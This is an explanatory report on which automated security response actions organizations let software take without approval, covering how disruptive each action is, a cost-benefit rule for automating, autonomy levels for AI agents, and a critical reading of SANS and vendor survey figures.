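# Which automated security response actions organizations enable: evidence from surveys and vendor data

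## Response actions and what it means to enable one

A security response action is a change that a person or a program makes to a computer, an account or a message because of a suspected attack. Examples include removing a phishing email from every mailbox it reached and cutting a laptop off the company network. Current security products can carry out most of these actions within seconds and without human approval, and customers can usually choose which of them a product may take this way. They choose differently for different actions because mistakenly isolating a server that hundreds of people depend on can do more harm than mistakenly removing one email.

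Most of the people who make these decisions work in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. They spend much of their day sorting alerts, many of which are false positives, or alerts triggered by harmless activity. For laptops and servers, a SOC relies on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on each computer, raises alerts and can carry out response actions there.

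Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects several security tools and runs playbooks across them. A playbook is a predefined sequence of response steps, and it can be very short. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* playbook takes a computer's ID, name or network address and sends Microsoft's EDR product the command to isolate that computer. Organizations that cannot staff a SOC around the clock can hire a managed detection and response (MDR) firm, which monitors the customer's systems and may act on them within agreed limits.

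People can do all of this by hand, and Microsoft described in 2020 how its own analysts did. They isolated a user's computer and arranged for a fresh installation, disabled compromised accounts and reset the passwords, and deleted phishing messages after saving a copy. They were more careful with servers and worked with IT staff or the application's owner. For service accounts, which programs use to sign in, they consulted the account's owner because a mistake could interrupt the business.

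### The main actions, roughly in order of disruption

Email purge removes a delivered message from mailboxes after a later check finds it malicious. Microsoft's version, zero-hour auto purge, searches the last 48 hours of delivered mail and moves the messages it flags to quarantine or the junk folder. Users get no notice, so after a false alert someone can miss an invoice or a contract without knowing it arrived. An administrator can release a quarantined message before it expires. Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365* gives a limit of 30 days for several kinds of quarantined item, after which nobody can recover them.

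Losing one email usually does little harm, but a faulty email rule can catch many at once. Microsoft's customer notice *EX1227432* (2026) reports that an updated rule about web links quarantined legitimate mail as phishing from 5 to 12 February 2026. Microsoft released the messages, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that it first had to repair the release process, and that some organizations were meanwhile calling their business partners to ask whether mail had got through.

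File quarantine moves a suspect file to a place where it cannot run and from which an administrator can restore it. The action described in Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* also stops running processes and deletes leftover data such as registry keys. If the alert is false, users lose a working program, possibly on many computers. To undo the action, an administrator runs a command on each affected computer, but some files that came from network locations may not be recoverable. Mistaken removals can also prompt unnecessary and more disruptive repairs. After an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus on 30 April 2026, some Windows computers lost legitimate DigiCert root certificates that they use to verify websites and programs. Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that some organizations mistook the alerts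 for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems.

Killing a process ends a running program. The user may lose unsaved work and has to restart the program, which is a minor problem on a single laptop. The problem is more serious when the process is part of the operating system, and detection engines have flagged such processes by mistake. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after an Apple update, SentinelOne's EDR product began flagging Mac system processes as malware, including the one behind the login window, and affected machines became unstable. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) records a similar fault that involved two standard Windows processes and may have stopped webcams from working.

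Blocking an IP address, a web address or a domain stops the organization's computers from connecting to it. Employees are likely to notice a mistaken block only if they use the site, as they would a payroll provider's. Deleting the entry from the blocklist lifts the block. ReliaQuest, a security vendor, advises customers to keep a safelist of legitimate business sites to limit the risk of blocking them by mistake. Blocking addresses inside the company's network requires more care, because a device's address can be reassigned to another device and blocking a router can cut the connection for everything behind it.

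Ending a user's sessions forces everyone signed in to that account, including an attacker, to sign in again. A forced password reset also makes a stolen password useless. Nobody can restore an ended session, but the user can normally start a new one in a minute or two. On 19 April 2025 a Microsoft process revoked the sign-in tokens of a Microsoft 365 administrator, and Microsoft's identity service blocked the account over "leaked credentials". Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), written by the administrator, describes a password reset as the easiest way to lift the block. Other organizations had many users locked out at once, and Microsoft told TechRadar, for *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, that it had generated the alerts inadvertently. Ending sessions disrupts software more than people. Prophet Security's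 *Automated Remediation in the SOC* gives the example of an identity that feeds a production pipeline, which goes down when the identity's session ends.

Host isolation cuts a computer off from the network except for its link to the security tool, through which the SOC can keep monitoring the machine and release it with a click. Until it is released, an employee whose laptop was wrongly isolated can do little work, and a wrongly isolated server is unavailable to everyone who uses it. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them. It also warns that a computer behind a full VPN tunnel loses contact with the security service too, and that one behind a web proxy may not recover. For a computer that stays stuck in isolation, Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* tells the administrator to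 download a release script specific to that machine, copy it over and run it there. False isolations can also happen in many places at once. On 2 February 2026, an outside reputation feed misclassified a harmless file, and SentinelOne's product raised false alerts in several regions and cut some customers' computers off the network, according to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026).

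Disabling an account signs the user out everywhere and blocks new sign-ins, so the person loses email, files and applications until an administrator enables the account again. If a payment system or backup job uses the account, it stops too, and someone has to fix the missed payments or backups. Analysts at Trend Micro's MDR service may isolate a host that is only at risk, for instance after signs of credential theft, but they disable an account only on clear evidence of abuse or spam coming from it. The sample rules in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* exempt critical service accounts and require a person's approval for any account with administrator rights. Microsoft also offers a milder alternative, "contain user", which leaves the account enabled but makes protected computers refuse certain connections from the user for up to five days.

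This order holds for typical targets but not for unusual ones. For example, killing the process behind a production database does more damage than isolating a spare laptop. Prophet Security ranks email as the least disruptive layer and says almost every team starts automating there. The claim about where teams start is plausible, but it is a vendor's impression.

### The modes in which an action can run

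When a tool that can isolate a host detects an attack, its response depends on which of roughly five modes the customer has chosen. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for security leaders who deploy AI agents, covers the same range with five levels modeled on those for self-driving cars. The last column below gives the nearest level for each mode.

| Mode | What the software does | What a person does | Nearest level in Zeltser |
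|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing beyond raising an alert | Decides and acts by hand | Manual |
| Recommend only | Proposes an action | Carries it out | Advisory |
| Approval gate | Prepares the action and waits | Accepts or rejects it | Supervised |
| Act and allow reversal | Acts at once, in a form that a person can undo or that expires | Reviews and reverses mistakes | Conditional |
| Act alone | Acts at once | At most audits the record later | Independent |

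The lower rows match only loosely, because Zeltser defines Conditional by the limits on what the AI may do, not by reversal. The important distinction is between the approval gate and the two modes below it, because only those two modes produce autonomous actions, which no person approves individually. In a summary for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser calls the move from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority on the scale.

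D3 Security sells a product with a mode in which an analyst must approve every command to isolate a host, disable an account, block an address or end a session. Microsoft, by contrast, added automatic device isolation to its Defender product in 2026. The software isolates a workstation without asking for approval. An analyst can release the workstation, and the isolation otherwise ends automatically after a time. In the case Microsoft published, at the direct-selling company QNET, 128 seconds passed between the first detection and the completed isolation, and nobody in the SOC acted in that interval. Microsoft chose the example, but it shows how quickly an analyst would have had to approve the isolation to match the automatic response.

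Vendors' terms are a poor guide to the mode. According to *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), vendors apply the word "autonomous" to products that still need a person for every action. The word "automatic" can also mislead in MDR contracts. Trend Micro lets customers set response actions to automatic or manual approval, but in both cases a Trend Micro analyst takes the action after seeing evidence of suspicious activity. The automatic setting removes only the customer's approval. Customers with that setting and customers whose software isolates hosts with no human involved could both tell a survey in good faith that isolation is automatic.

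### What "automated" can mean in a statistic

Even when the mode is clear, a percentage for "automated response" can measure very different things. Suppose, for example, that a hypothetical company has 2,000 laptops, 200 servers and 400 security incidents a year.

A hypothetical company owns an EDR product that can isolate hosts automatically. A survey that asks about tools will count the company as automated, even if the feature has been off since purchase. If the company has switched the feature on, it also counts toward the opt-in rate, the share of customers able to use an automated action who have switched it on. If it did so only for laptops, coverage is 91% of its computers but none of its servers, where a wrong isolation would do the most harm. The feature may also be on for a year and never fire because no alert reached the required confidence. If it did fire, in 12 of 400 incidents,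 automation handled 3% of incidents. The same company can thus correctly appear as a yes in one survey, as 91% in an inventory of settings, and as 3% in a count of incidents.

Real products show the same gaps. SentinelOne's false alerts of February 2026 reached customers in several regions, but computers lost their network connection only where, in the company's words, "enforcement policies are enabled". Customers who had left enforcement off received alerts but had no outage. Microsoft's automatic isolation works only on workstations, so a customer who has enabled it may still isolate every server by hand.

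The automated share of response activity also depends on which actions are counted. An organization may purge emails thousands of times a month and isolate a host twice. If a vendor counts all response actions together, the automated share can be close to 100% even though every host isolation still waits for a person.

### Choosing actions by benefit and regret

*High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) describes a widely applicable way to decide which response actions may run without human approval. The laboratory had noticed that many organizations insisted on having their own staff review each action, yet for nearly two decades had let antivirus vendors take the same kinds of action on their computers without seeing how the vendors decided. It advised organizations to ask when to automate an action instead of whether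 to, and to place each case on a grid of benefit and regret. Benefit depends largely on how well confirmed the threat is, and regret is the disruption the action may cause.

Automation was already accepted practice where benefit is high and regret is low, as with removing known malware or locking an account after repeated failed logins. The laboratory saw the best opportunity for new automation where the threat is unconfirmed but the action breaks nothing, such as blocking a suspect IP address that nobody in the organization has ever tried to reach. Vendors rarely take such actions by default because the actions depend on local policy and conditions. Cases with high benefit and high regret, such as a compromised website that the business cannot do without, need a level of oversight that depends on how much risk the organization will accept. The laboratory advised against automating a disruptive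 response to an unconfirmed threat until further investigation moves the case elsewhere on the grid. It thought that most organizations that automated nothing were stuck with such cases, unable to judge either the threat or the damage a response might do.

The grid contains no numbers, but an ordinary comparison of expected costs lies behind it. Let p be the probability that the alert reflects a real attack. Let C be the cost of the action if the alert is false, and L the loss that the organization avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person. Acting at once gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

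p > C / (C + L)

The probability threshold for acting automatically can vary widely, as these invented figures show. Wrongly purging an email costs $5 in lost time, and leaving a phishing email in place until an analyst reviews it costs $500 on average. The threshold is 5/505, so the software should purge the email whenever the probability of a real attack is above about 1%. Wrongly disabling a payment account costs $200,000 in missed payments and repairs, and leaving a compromised one active until an analyst reviews it costs $100,000. The threshold is 200,000/300,000, or 67%. If an alert is 60% likely to be real, the company should purge the email immediately but have a person review the payment account before disabling it, even though an attack on the account costs far more.

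L is only the damage that happens during the wait, so it depends on how the SOC is staffed. If nobody is on shift at night and the loss from waiting rises to $400,000, the threshold for the payment account falls to 33%. C depends on how easily the action can be reversed. If the company learns to restore the account before the next payment run and a mistake then costs $20,000, the daytime threshold drops from 67% to 17%. Microsoft states that its automatic isolation acts only on verdicts it keeps at 99% precision, meaning 99 in 100 are right. At that level, isolation is justified under the rule as long as a wrong one costs less than 99 times the loss avoided. Most workstations will easily meet that condition.

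The rule treats each alert separately, but a bad detection rule or reputation feed sets off false alerts on many machines in the same hour. Losing every laptop in a department for a morning can do far more harm than the same number of isolations spread over a year, and a precision figure from ordinary weeks is little help on such a day. The rule also assumes that fast action against a real attacker always helps. By 2020, Microsoft's analysts had learned that when an intruder already has several ways back in, partial cleanup can alert the intruder, who may then spread further or start destroying data. They found that deleting phishing emails often doesn't alert the intruder, while cleaning a host or reclaiming an account very likely does. Against such an intruder, L may be close to zero, or negative, for the actions where C is already high.

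### Recording the decision

Few of these quantities are known exactly, and security leaders who use Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, write down a judgment instead. The matrix has one row for each workflow in which an AI agent could make a costly or irreversible mistake. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for its actions, when a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and what would prompt the leaders to reconsider the decision.

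The level of autonomy applies to each kind of action, not to the agent as a whole. Zeltser distinguishes reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting because mistakes in each have different consequences. An agent that hunts for phishing messages may read every mailbox on its own while a person approves each deletion. To decide whether an agent can have more autonomy, Zeltser compares how far a mistake would spread with how fast someone could reverse it, which is another way of describing C in the formula. A team can therefore widen an agent's autonomy by changing the action. If the agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, it can handle routine removals alone.

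Permission under the matrix is temporary, and each row has an expiry date. An agent might start at the Supervised level, move up after a good record, and lose the higher level after removing, say, two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to the underlying model also reopens the decision, since the agent's record comes from the previous version.

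## SANS surveys on how much incident response is automated

Organizations rarely publish which response actions they let software take on its own, so outsiders depend mostly on surveys. The training organization SANS runs several a year. In the two most relevant to automated response, about four in five respondents had automated at least part of their response, and no more than 16% had automated it fully. Neither survey distinguishes between respondents who automate purging emails and those who automate disabling accounts.

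### Who answers and who pays

SANS recruits survey respondents largely from its own community, which *2025 Research Projects* (2025), a SANS brochure for sponsors, puts at more than 400,000 security professionals, 43% of them practitioners and 41% executives or managers. For a 2020 survey on security spending, SANS planned to ask 20 to 25 questions, collect responses for at least six weeks, and promote the survey through its newsletters, social media and weekly emails to people who had opted in. Partner groups sometimes help promote surveys. For example, *Take the SANS* (2025), a calendar entry from WiCyS, a group for women in cybersecurity, linked to a SANS workforce survey and offered respondents a chance to win a $100 gift card.

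Respondents recruited this way are self-selected. They follow security news closely enough to see the invitation, and many work for employers that pay for training, which costs $9,000 a class on average. These employers probably automate more than the typical company, so the SANS figures are more likely to overstate automation across organizations than to understate it. The percentages are also shares of respondents, even where the reports describe them as shares of organizations.

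Security vendors sponsor the surveys. In 2025 each sponsor received a report with the sponsor's branding, an anonymized data set and the contact details of at least 500 potential customers who had agreed to share them. Sponsors at the highest level also got a 15-minute speaking slot. SANS's *2024 Detection & Response Survey* (2024), a sales sheet for that year's edition, offered sponsors co-ownership of all the content for their sales and marketing departments to use. Sponsors of the 2020 spending survey could review the results and a draft of the paper.

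SANS instructors write the reports, and SANS (2026) describes its Detection and Response Survey as "independent, vendor-neutral". Sponsorship probably affects how companies describe the results more than the results themselves. A company that sells automation has a reason to pick the figures that make automation look scarcest, and to describe them more strongly than the report does.

### The Detection and Response Survey

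When asked "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?", 66% of respondents to the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) answered "partially", 13% "fully" and 15% "not at all", while 6% did not know. Lemon does not give the number of respondents, but the counts and percentages for industries and headquarters imply about 295. Banking and finance, technology, and cybersecurity companies each employed about 17% of them, and nearly half worked for organizations headquartered in the United States. The report came out in December 2025, and SANS will present the next edition on 9 December 2026.

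A year earlier, the *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) found that 64% of respondents had partly automated incident response, 16% had fully automated it, 15% had no automation and 5% were unsure. It was the survey's first edition and had almost 400 respondents.

The question covers integration but not whether a person must approve each action. A company whose software prepares every host isolation and then waits for an analyst's click could fairly answer "fully". "Partially" covers an even wider range, from a company with a single playbook that purges phishing emails to one whose software isolates hosts and disables accounts everywhere except on a few critical systems. Two-thirds of respondents answered "partially", so the survey cannot show whether most organizations require approval for any particular action.

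Answers in the 2024 edition differed with the wording of the question. When Lemon asked a second question, "How do you currently respond to detected cyber threats?", 8% chose fully automated systems, half the share who had reported full integration. Another 68% chose semi-automated systems and 23% chose manual intervention. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of those with "fully" integrated automation did not regard their response as fully automated, and at least a few people with automated mechanisms described their response as manual, since only 20% had no automation or were unsure whether they had any.

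In the 2025 survey, full automation was most common in large enterprises, where 24% or more reported it, while smaller organizations made up most of the 15% with no automation. Lemon does not define "large" in this passage or give the number of respondents behind the 24%. The whole survey had about 295 respondents, so the figure may rest on a few dozen answers or fewer. The link with size was less clear in the 2024 report, where Lemon found manual response in organizations of every size, from those with fewer than 100 employees to multinationals.

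### Playbooks, scripts and speed

Most of this automation follows rules that people wrote in advance. In 2025, 76% of respondents used predefined playbooks to connect detection to response, up from 74%, and 36% used machine learning, up from 35%. Use of custom scripts fell from 64% to 61%, and integration with SOAR tools fell from 62% to 57%. The high figure for playbooks is weak evidence of autonomous action. A playbook can isolate a host without human approval, but it can also wait for approval, or only collect information about an alert and open a ticket. In both years, about half of respondents still connected to affected systems themselves and typed commands.

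Response speed might be a better sign of autonomy, since a person can hardly review an alert and approve an action within seconds. The share of respondents who typically respond to confirmed threats within seconds fell from 8% in 2024 to 3% in 2025. The share responding within minutes barely changed, from 41% to 40%, and the share responding within hours rose from 33% to 38%. Lemon thinks incidents have become more complex, particularly in the cloud, so teams must check and scope them carefully before they act.

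Some of the fall may come from a change in the question's wording between the two editions. In 2024 the question defined responding as the moment when the organization could "start scoping and containment". In 2025 it defined response time as the time between initial detection and "scoping/containment". If a team's software opens an investigation five seconds after an alert and contains the attack ten minutes later, the team could have answered "within seconds" in 2024 and "within minutes" in 2025 without having slowed down.

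The share of organizations using autonomous action could also be higher than 3%. Microsoft's automatic isolation at QNET took just over two minutes, so a respondent would have had to record it as "within minutes". And the question asks about the typical response, so an organization that purges emails instantly but takes an hour over everything else may well have answered "within hours".

### Why full automation fell from 16% to 13%

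Lemon writes that the fall in full automation likely reflects "ongoing caution around false positives and business impact". The survey did not test this explanation. The report includes no questions about why respondents had or had not automated responses, or whether they had switched off an automated action during the year.

Some of the other answers are consistent with a retreat from automation. The share of respondents who called false positives a main challenge in detection rose from 64% to 73%, and the share who encountered them very frequently rose from 13% to 20%. But Lemon does not report whether the respondents with the most false positives also had the least automation, which would help test the connection. A retreat also fits poorly with respondents' expectations. In 2025, 47% expected the role of automation to increase significantly over the next few years, up from 36%.

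The difference of three percentage points could also be due to chance, since it amounts to nine people among about 295 respondents and compares two separate groups of volunteers. The share with any automated response, full or partial, barely changed, from 80% to 79%.

Vendors have nevertheless repeated the explanation in a stronger form. OPSWAT, a security company that distributes the 2025 report, presents the 13% under the heading "Full Automation Adoption Drops" and says that only a fraction of organizations "trust fully automated response". The question behind the 13% did not mention trust. An organization can trust software to isolate a laptop and still lack full automation because it has no staff to build playbooks or because its tools do not work together.

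### What the SOC Survey covers

People often cite a different SANS study, the annual SOC Survey, on the same question. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 practitioners, about 150 of whom also completed a second part on technology and metrics. Another 69 security executives filled in a separate questionnaire. Of the practitioners, 79% used AI or machine learning tools. That total includes 36% whose SOC had made the tools a defined part of its operations and 43% who used them outside any defined workflow.

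The published report gives neither a breakdown by response action nor an overall figure for automated response. The 79% includes analysts who ask a chatbot to explain a line in a log, and the 36% includes SOCs that have adopted AI only to sort alerts or draft reports, so respondents in either group may isolate every host by hand.

A few survey questions relate to automated response but don't measure it. Crowley asked whether organizations handled SOC activities, including incident response and remediation, themselves or outsourced them. On another question, about what prompts the SOC to respond, 86% named alerts from endpoint security. Software therefore often raises the alarm, but the result doesn't show whether people or software act on it. The executives ranked a lack of automation just behind a lack of visibility among the barriers to using their SOC fully, which shows that they want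 more automation but not how much they have.

The survey's reputation on this point may come partly from its publicity. GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, promises data on "AI adoption in detection and response workflows" in its introduction to Crowley's report, so a reader could reasonably expect figures on response actions.

The previous edition, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), does not fill the gap. It also omits the total number of respondents, though the industry counts suggest about 450. In that survey, 40% used AI tools outside their defined operations, and 42% of SOCs used such tools without customizing them. The figures on automation cover work other than incident response. For example, 48% described their threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm, as partially automated with vendor tools, and 69% reported their metrics through manual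 or mostly manual processes. The item closest to a response action measured satisfaction with incident response capabilities. Respondents were most satisfied with EDR and with containing adversaries, but the survey did not distinguish containment by an analyst from containment by software.

Crowley announced that SANS would release the anonymized individual responses to the 2026 survey, and invited other researchers to analyze them. The data would allow new comparisons, such as between AI use in banks and in government. It could show which response actions run automatically only if the questionnaire asked about them, and neither report indicates that it did.

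### The 39% in the 2026 AI survey

One SANS figure links AI and automated response. Robbins (2026), an engineer at the automation vendor Swimlane, writes in the company blog post *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* that "automated incident response sits at 39% adoption" and takes this as a sign that organizations place little trust in AI so far.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) lists the most common uses of AI in security. Incident investigation leads with 47%, followed by anomaly detection and "automated incident response" with 39% each, then forensic investigation and summarizing security issues with 35% each. The report doesn't define "automated incident response", and it provides neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered it. A respondent could have selected this item for an AI agent that disables accounts on its own, one that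 picks a playbook and waits for approval, or a chatbot that drafts steps for an analyst to carry out.

Bromiley doesn't say whether the 39% is a share of all 536 respondents or only of the 78% who actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy. It represents about 209 people in the first case and about 163, or 30% of the whole sample, in the second. Neither figure can be generalized to all organizations, because every respondent's organization was already implementing AI or planning to. Bromiley also gives no 2025 figure for this use, so the 39% doesn't show whether it is growing.

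Other answers in the survey suggest that AI acts without approval in far fewer than 39% of these organizations. Of the respondents using AI, 7% (about 5% of all respondents) described their deployment as fully autonomous, which the questionnaire defined as operating "with very little oversight". Another 33% had deployed AI without depending on it, and 21% were still experimenting. The comparison is imperfect because an organization could let AI quarantine files without approval and still not consider its whole deployment fully autonomous. But when SANS announced the results, it also said that most practitioners were still piloting AI or using it in a supporting role.

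Bromiley also reports that 37% of respondents were confident in AI's decisions "without human interaction" for incident response, and 30% for confirming that a threat is real. The order is odd, because someone who doubts AI's ability to confirm a threat has a reason to doubt its response to one. Respondents may have had milder responses in mind, or may have assumed that a person or another tool had already confirmed the threat. They could also be confident in AI's decisions without having enabled any automated actions.

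Robbins gives a figure of 37% for trust as well, but derives it differently. In the survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and Robbins concludes that only the remaining 37% trust it. That does not follow, because a team can find that its AI raises too many false alarms and still rely on it to classify threats, which 49% were confident it could do alone. The 37% may also include people who have barely used the tools.

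Several of the people who interpret these figures work for companies that sell the technology. Bromiley, who wrote the SANS report, is a SANS instructor and also works at Prophet Security, whose products automate SOC investigations. Another instructor, Foster Nethercott, designed the survey. The report covers AI's failures at least as much as its successes, so it does not read like an advertisement, but "automated incident response" is so vague that vendors can interpret the 39% however they like.

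### The 45% from 2018

An older SANS figure appears to show that automated response was already widespread in 2018. *Endpoint Protection and Response* (Neely, 2018) reports on a survey of 277 IT professionals that SANS ran in March and April of that year, sponsored by the security vendor Malwarebytes. Its summary of key findings gives the share using "fully automated response processes" as 45%.

A later chart contradicts the summary's figure for full automation. Asked "How automated and scalable is your remediation process for endpoints?", 12% of respondents said it was fully automated, 45% partly automated and 38% not automated, while 5% did not know. The text beside the chart also gives 12% for full automation. The summary almost certainly mislabels the partly automated share as fully automated.

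Even the corrected figure covers only remediation, the part of response that involves cleaning or rebuilding a computer after an attack. In the typical incident Neely describes, the analyst has already isolated the machine by then. The answer "fully automated" meant that the organization could repair all affected computers remotely and verify the result. "Partly" meant that it could send some repairs to some types of computer. Both answers describe what the organization could do remotely, and a technician might still have to start each repair.

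The table puts the SANS questions on overall automation side by side. The remaining respondents in each row were unsure or gave another answer.

| Source | What respondents described | Fully automated | Partly or semi-automated | Manual or not automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neely, 2018 | How they repair endpoints after an attack | 12% | 45% | 38% |
| Lemon, 2024 | Whether they have integrated automated response | 16% | 64% | 15% |
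| Lemon, 2024 | How they currently respond to threats | 8% | 68% | 23% |
| Lemon, 2025 | Whether they have integrated automated response | 13% | 66% | 15% |

The table's figures for full automation are almost the same in 2018 and 2025, but the survey questions differ too much to conclude that little changed. A company that could remotely wipe and rebuild any laptop when a technician gave the command counted as fully automated in 2018. The same company would have answered "partially" at most in 2025 if its analysts still isolated hosts and disabled accounts by hand.

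## Surveys that ask about particular actions

Some surveys cover narrower tasks than "automated response", and a few cover individual actions. The newest comes from Tines, which sells security automation software. Tines surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners and published the results in November 2026 in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't*. It found that 64% of respondents used AI to detect threats or anomalies, and 26% used it for containment, "such as isolating a host or disabling an account".

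The 26% is about 18 people. Even if Tines had drawn its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, and the company says the results describe the respondents, not the industry. The question also covers at least two actions, so a team that lets AI isolate laptops but not act on accounts would give the same answer as a team that does the opposite.

A team could say it uses AI for containment even if the AI only recommends disabling an account and an analyst then does it. Another answer in the survey suggests that this is common. Only 9% of respondents, about six people, described their AI as heavily integrated and free to act on some decisions. Even if all six use AI for containment, about 12 others do too and did not describe their AI that way. Some of those 12 may still let AI isolate a few machines without approval, since a team can do that without considering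 its AI "heavily integrated". And some of the six may let AI act alone only on milder decisions, such as closing false positives.

The 26% could also miss automatic containment that involves no AI. If a company's EDR product uses a fixed rule to isolate any computer that starts encrypting files in bulk, the company may well say that it does not use AI for containment. Such rules are common. In Lemon's 2025 survey for SANS, about twice as many respondents connected detection to response with predefined playbooks as with machine learning. The share of organizations that contain attacks automatically could therefore be higher or lower than the Tines figure.

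Tines also found that 91% of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The 91% and the 9% come from different questions, so it is a coincidence that they add up to 100%. A team could give AI more autonomy by letting it close more false positives, without letting it isolate a host.

### Detection and containment in other recent surveys

Two other vendor surveys cover both detection and containment. In *Chapter 4* of Darktrace's survey report, which deals with tools, 72% of respondents named threat detection and anomaly spotting as an area where AI has the greatest impact, and 48% named automated response and containment. BlinkOps' *2025 State of AI-Driven Security Automation* reports that 53% of organizations planned to use AI agents to detect and classify threats, and 43% planned to use them to automatically isolate users or devices that behave abnormally.

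Detection leads by 38 percentage points in the Tines survey, which asked about current use, by 24 points in Darktrace's question about impact, and by 10 points in BlinkOps' question about plans. The gap may be smaller for plans than for current use because many teams want automated containment but don't have it yet. The three samples differ too much to confirm this, and all three companies sell products in this market.

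The Darktrace and BlinkOps figures do not measure how many organizations use these automated actions. A respondent can believe that AI has a great impact on containment even if an analyst approves every action, and Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports that only 14% of respondents let AI take remediation actions independently. In the BlinkOps survey, 52% still expected human oversight in high-risk scenarios, so some of the planned isolation would probably need human approval.

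Several surveys from 2026 cover work close to containment. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the AI vendor Dropzone AI found 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. An investigation ends with a verdict on an alert, which a person or system still has to act on. Dropzone also found that 39% had AI in full production for a broader category of tasks, such as incident response and threat hunting. Neither figure shows how many let AI isolate a host.

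Woollacott (2026), in *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*, reports that 68% of threat detections still need a person to resolve them, according to the network security company ExtraHop. This is a share of detections, not of organizations. Software may have resolved some of the other 32% by closing them as false positives, which changes nothing on the affected computer, so the figure doesn't show how often software contains a threat.

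Owning automation tools is also weak evidence that an organization automates its responses. In BridgerWise Research's *AI in the SOC* (2026), a European survey with just over 50 valid responses, 54% of respondents used playbooks run by SOAR software, but they were as likely as those without SOAR to name insufficient automation as a challenge. The report describes fully automated workflows as relatively rare.

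### Phishing response and other processes

Surveys of automation more often ask about whole processes, such as handling phishing reports, than about single actions. SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), a separate survey from Lemon's of the same year, found that 52% of organizations had automated phishing response, 43% vulnerability management and 42% data enrichment. Breach response and cloud security configuration remained future priorities.

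Phishing response is the only one of the three leading processes that normally includes response actions. Vulnerability management means finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Data enrichment adds background to an alert, such as the owner of a computer or the reputation of a web address. Isolating hosts and disabling accounts belong mostly to breach response, which organizations had largely postponed.

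The 52% is also an uncertain measure of how many organizations automate email purge. When an employee reports a suspicious message, a typical playbook extracts the sender, links and attachments, checks them against lists of known threats, and searches for copies in other mailboxes. It may then remove the copies, block the sender and reset the password of anyone who entered it on a fake page. A team that has automated only the checks and the search can reasonably say it has automated phishing response, even if an analyst approves every removal.

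The 52% figure might also leave out some automatic purging. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes delivered messages without a playbook, so respondents who think of automation as something the SOC builds might not count it. The actual share of organizations that purge email automatically could therefore be higher or lower.

Palo Alto Networks' *The State of Security Automation* (2022), an earlier vendor survey, covered 266 IT and security professionals, mostly in North America, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Phishing response was again the most commonly automated process, at 37%, and 29% had automated vulnerability management. One respondent said that automation had made the response more than ten times faster but that "phishing still needs a personal investigation for multilayered links". This team had probably automated much of the process while keeping a person involved.

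Response times in the same survey do not show how many teams purged email automatically. For phishing alerts, 40% of respondents said resolution took 30 to 60 minutes, and 29% said one to four hours. But 30 to 60 minutes was the shortest answer available, so a team whose software removed phishing messages within seconds had no accurate answer to choose.

Phishing probably comes first partly because it is so common. Among Palo Alto Networks' respondents, 74% placed phishing alerts among their three most frequent types of incident, ahead of malware at 56%. One respondent complained that vendors promote automation for rare events when teams need it "for our common tasks, not once-per-year occurrences". Automating phishing response is attractive because automating a frequent task saves more time and mistakenly purging an email usually does little harm.

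The rise from 37% in Palo Alto Networks' 2022 figure to 52% in SANS's 2024 figure may reflect real growth. The largest group of SANS respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which Palo Alto Networks' sample excluded. Lemon's 2025 results linked larger organizations with more automation, so this difference should have lowered the SANS figure. However, SANS recruits from people who follow security training, and the two questionnaires may have described the process differently.

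Plans to automate can be a poor forecast of what organizations later do, as breach response shows. Roughly 8% of Palo Alto Networks' respondents had automated it, and 22% planned to do so within 18 months, more than for any other process. That period ended in 2023, but in June 2024 SANS still described breach response as a future priority. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the 22% may have carried out their plans. Even so, this is a reason for caution about the 91% in the Tines survey and the 43% in the BlinkOps survey.

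Other surveys rank the processes differently because they divide them differently. ThreatQuotient's *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Automation Adoption* (2024) lists incident response, threat hunting and phishing analysis as the uses that remain popular from year to year. Phishing analysis determines whether a message is malicious but need not include removing it. An SC Magazine survey with 142 responses, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, ranked malware first among automated uses, followed by repeated failed logins and phishing.

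Failed logins are the closest any of these process surveys comes to actions on accounts. Software commonly responds to them by locking the account, which the Johns Hopkins laboratory already counted as accepted practice in 2018. The lock often expires automatically and mainly stops someone from guessing the password. Disabling the account of an employee who is signed in is far more disruptive, so a high rank for failed logins does not show that organizations automate disabling accounts.

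### Manual and automated actions in 2019

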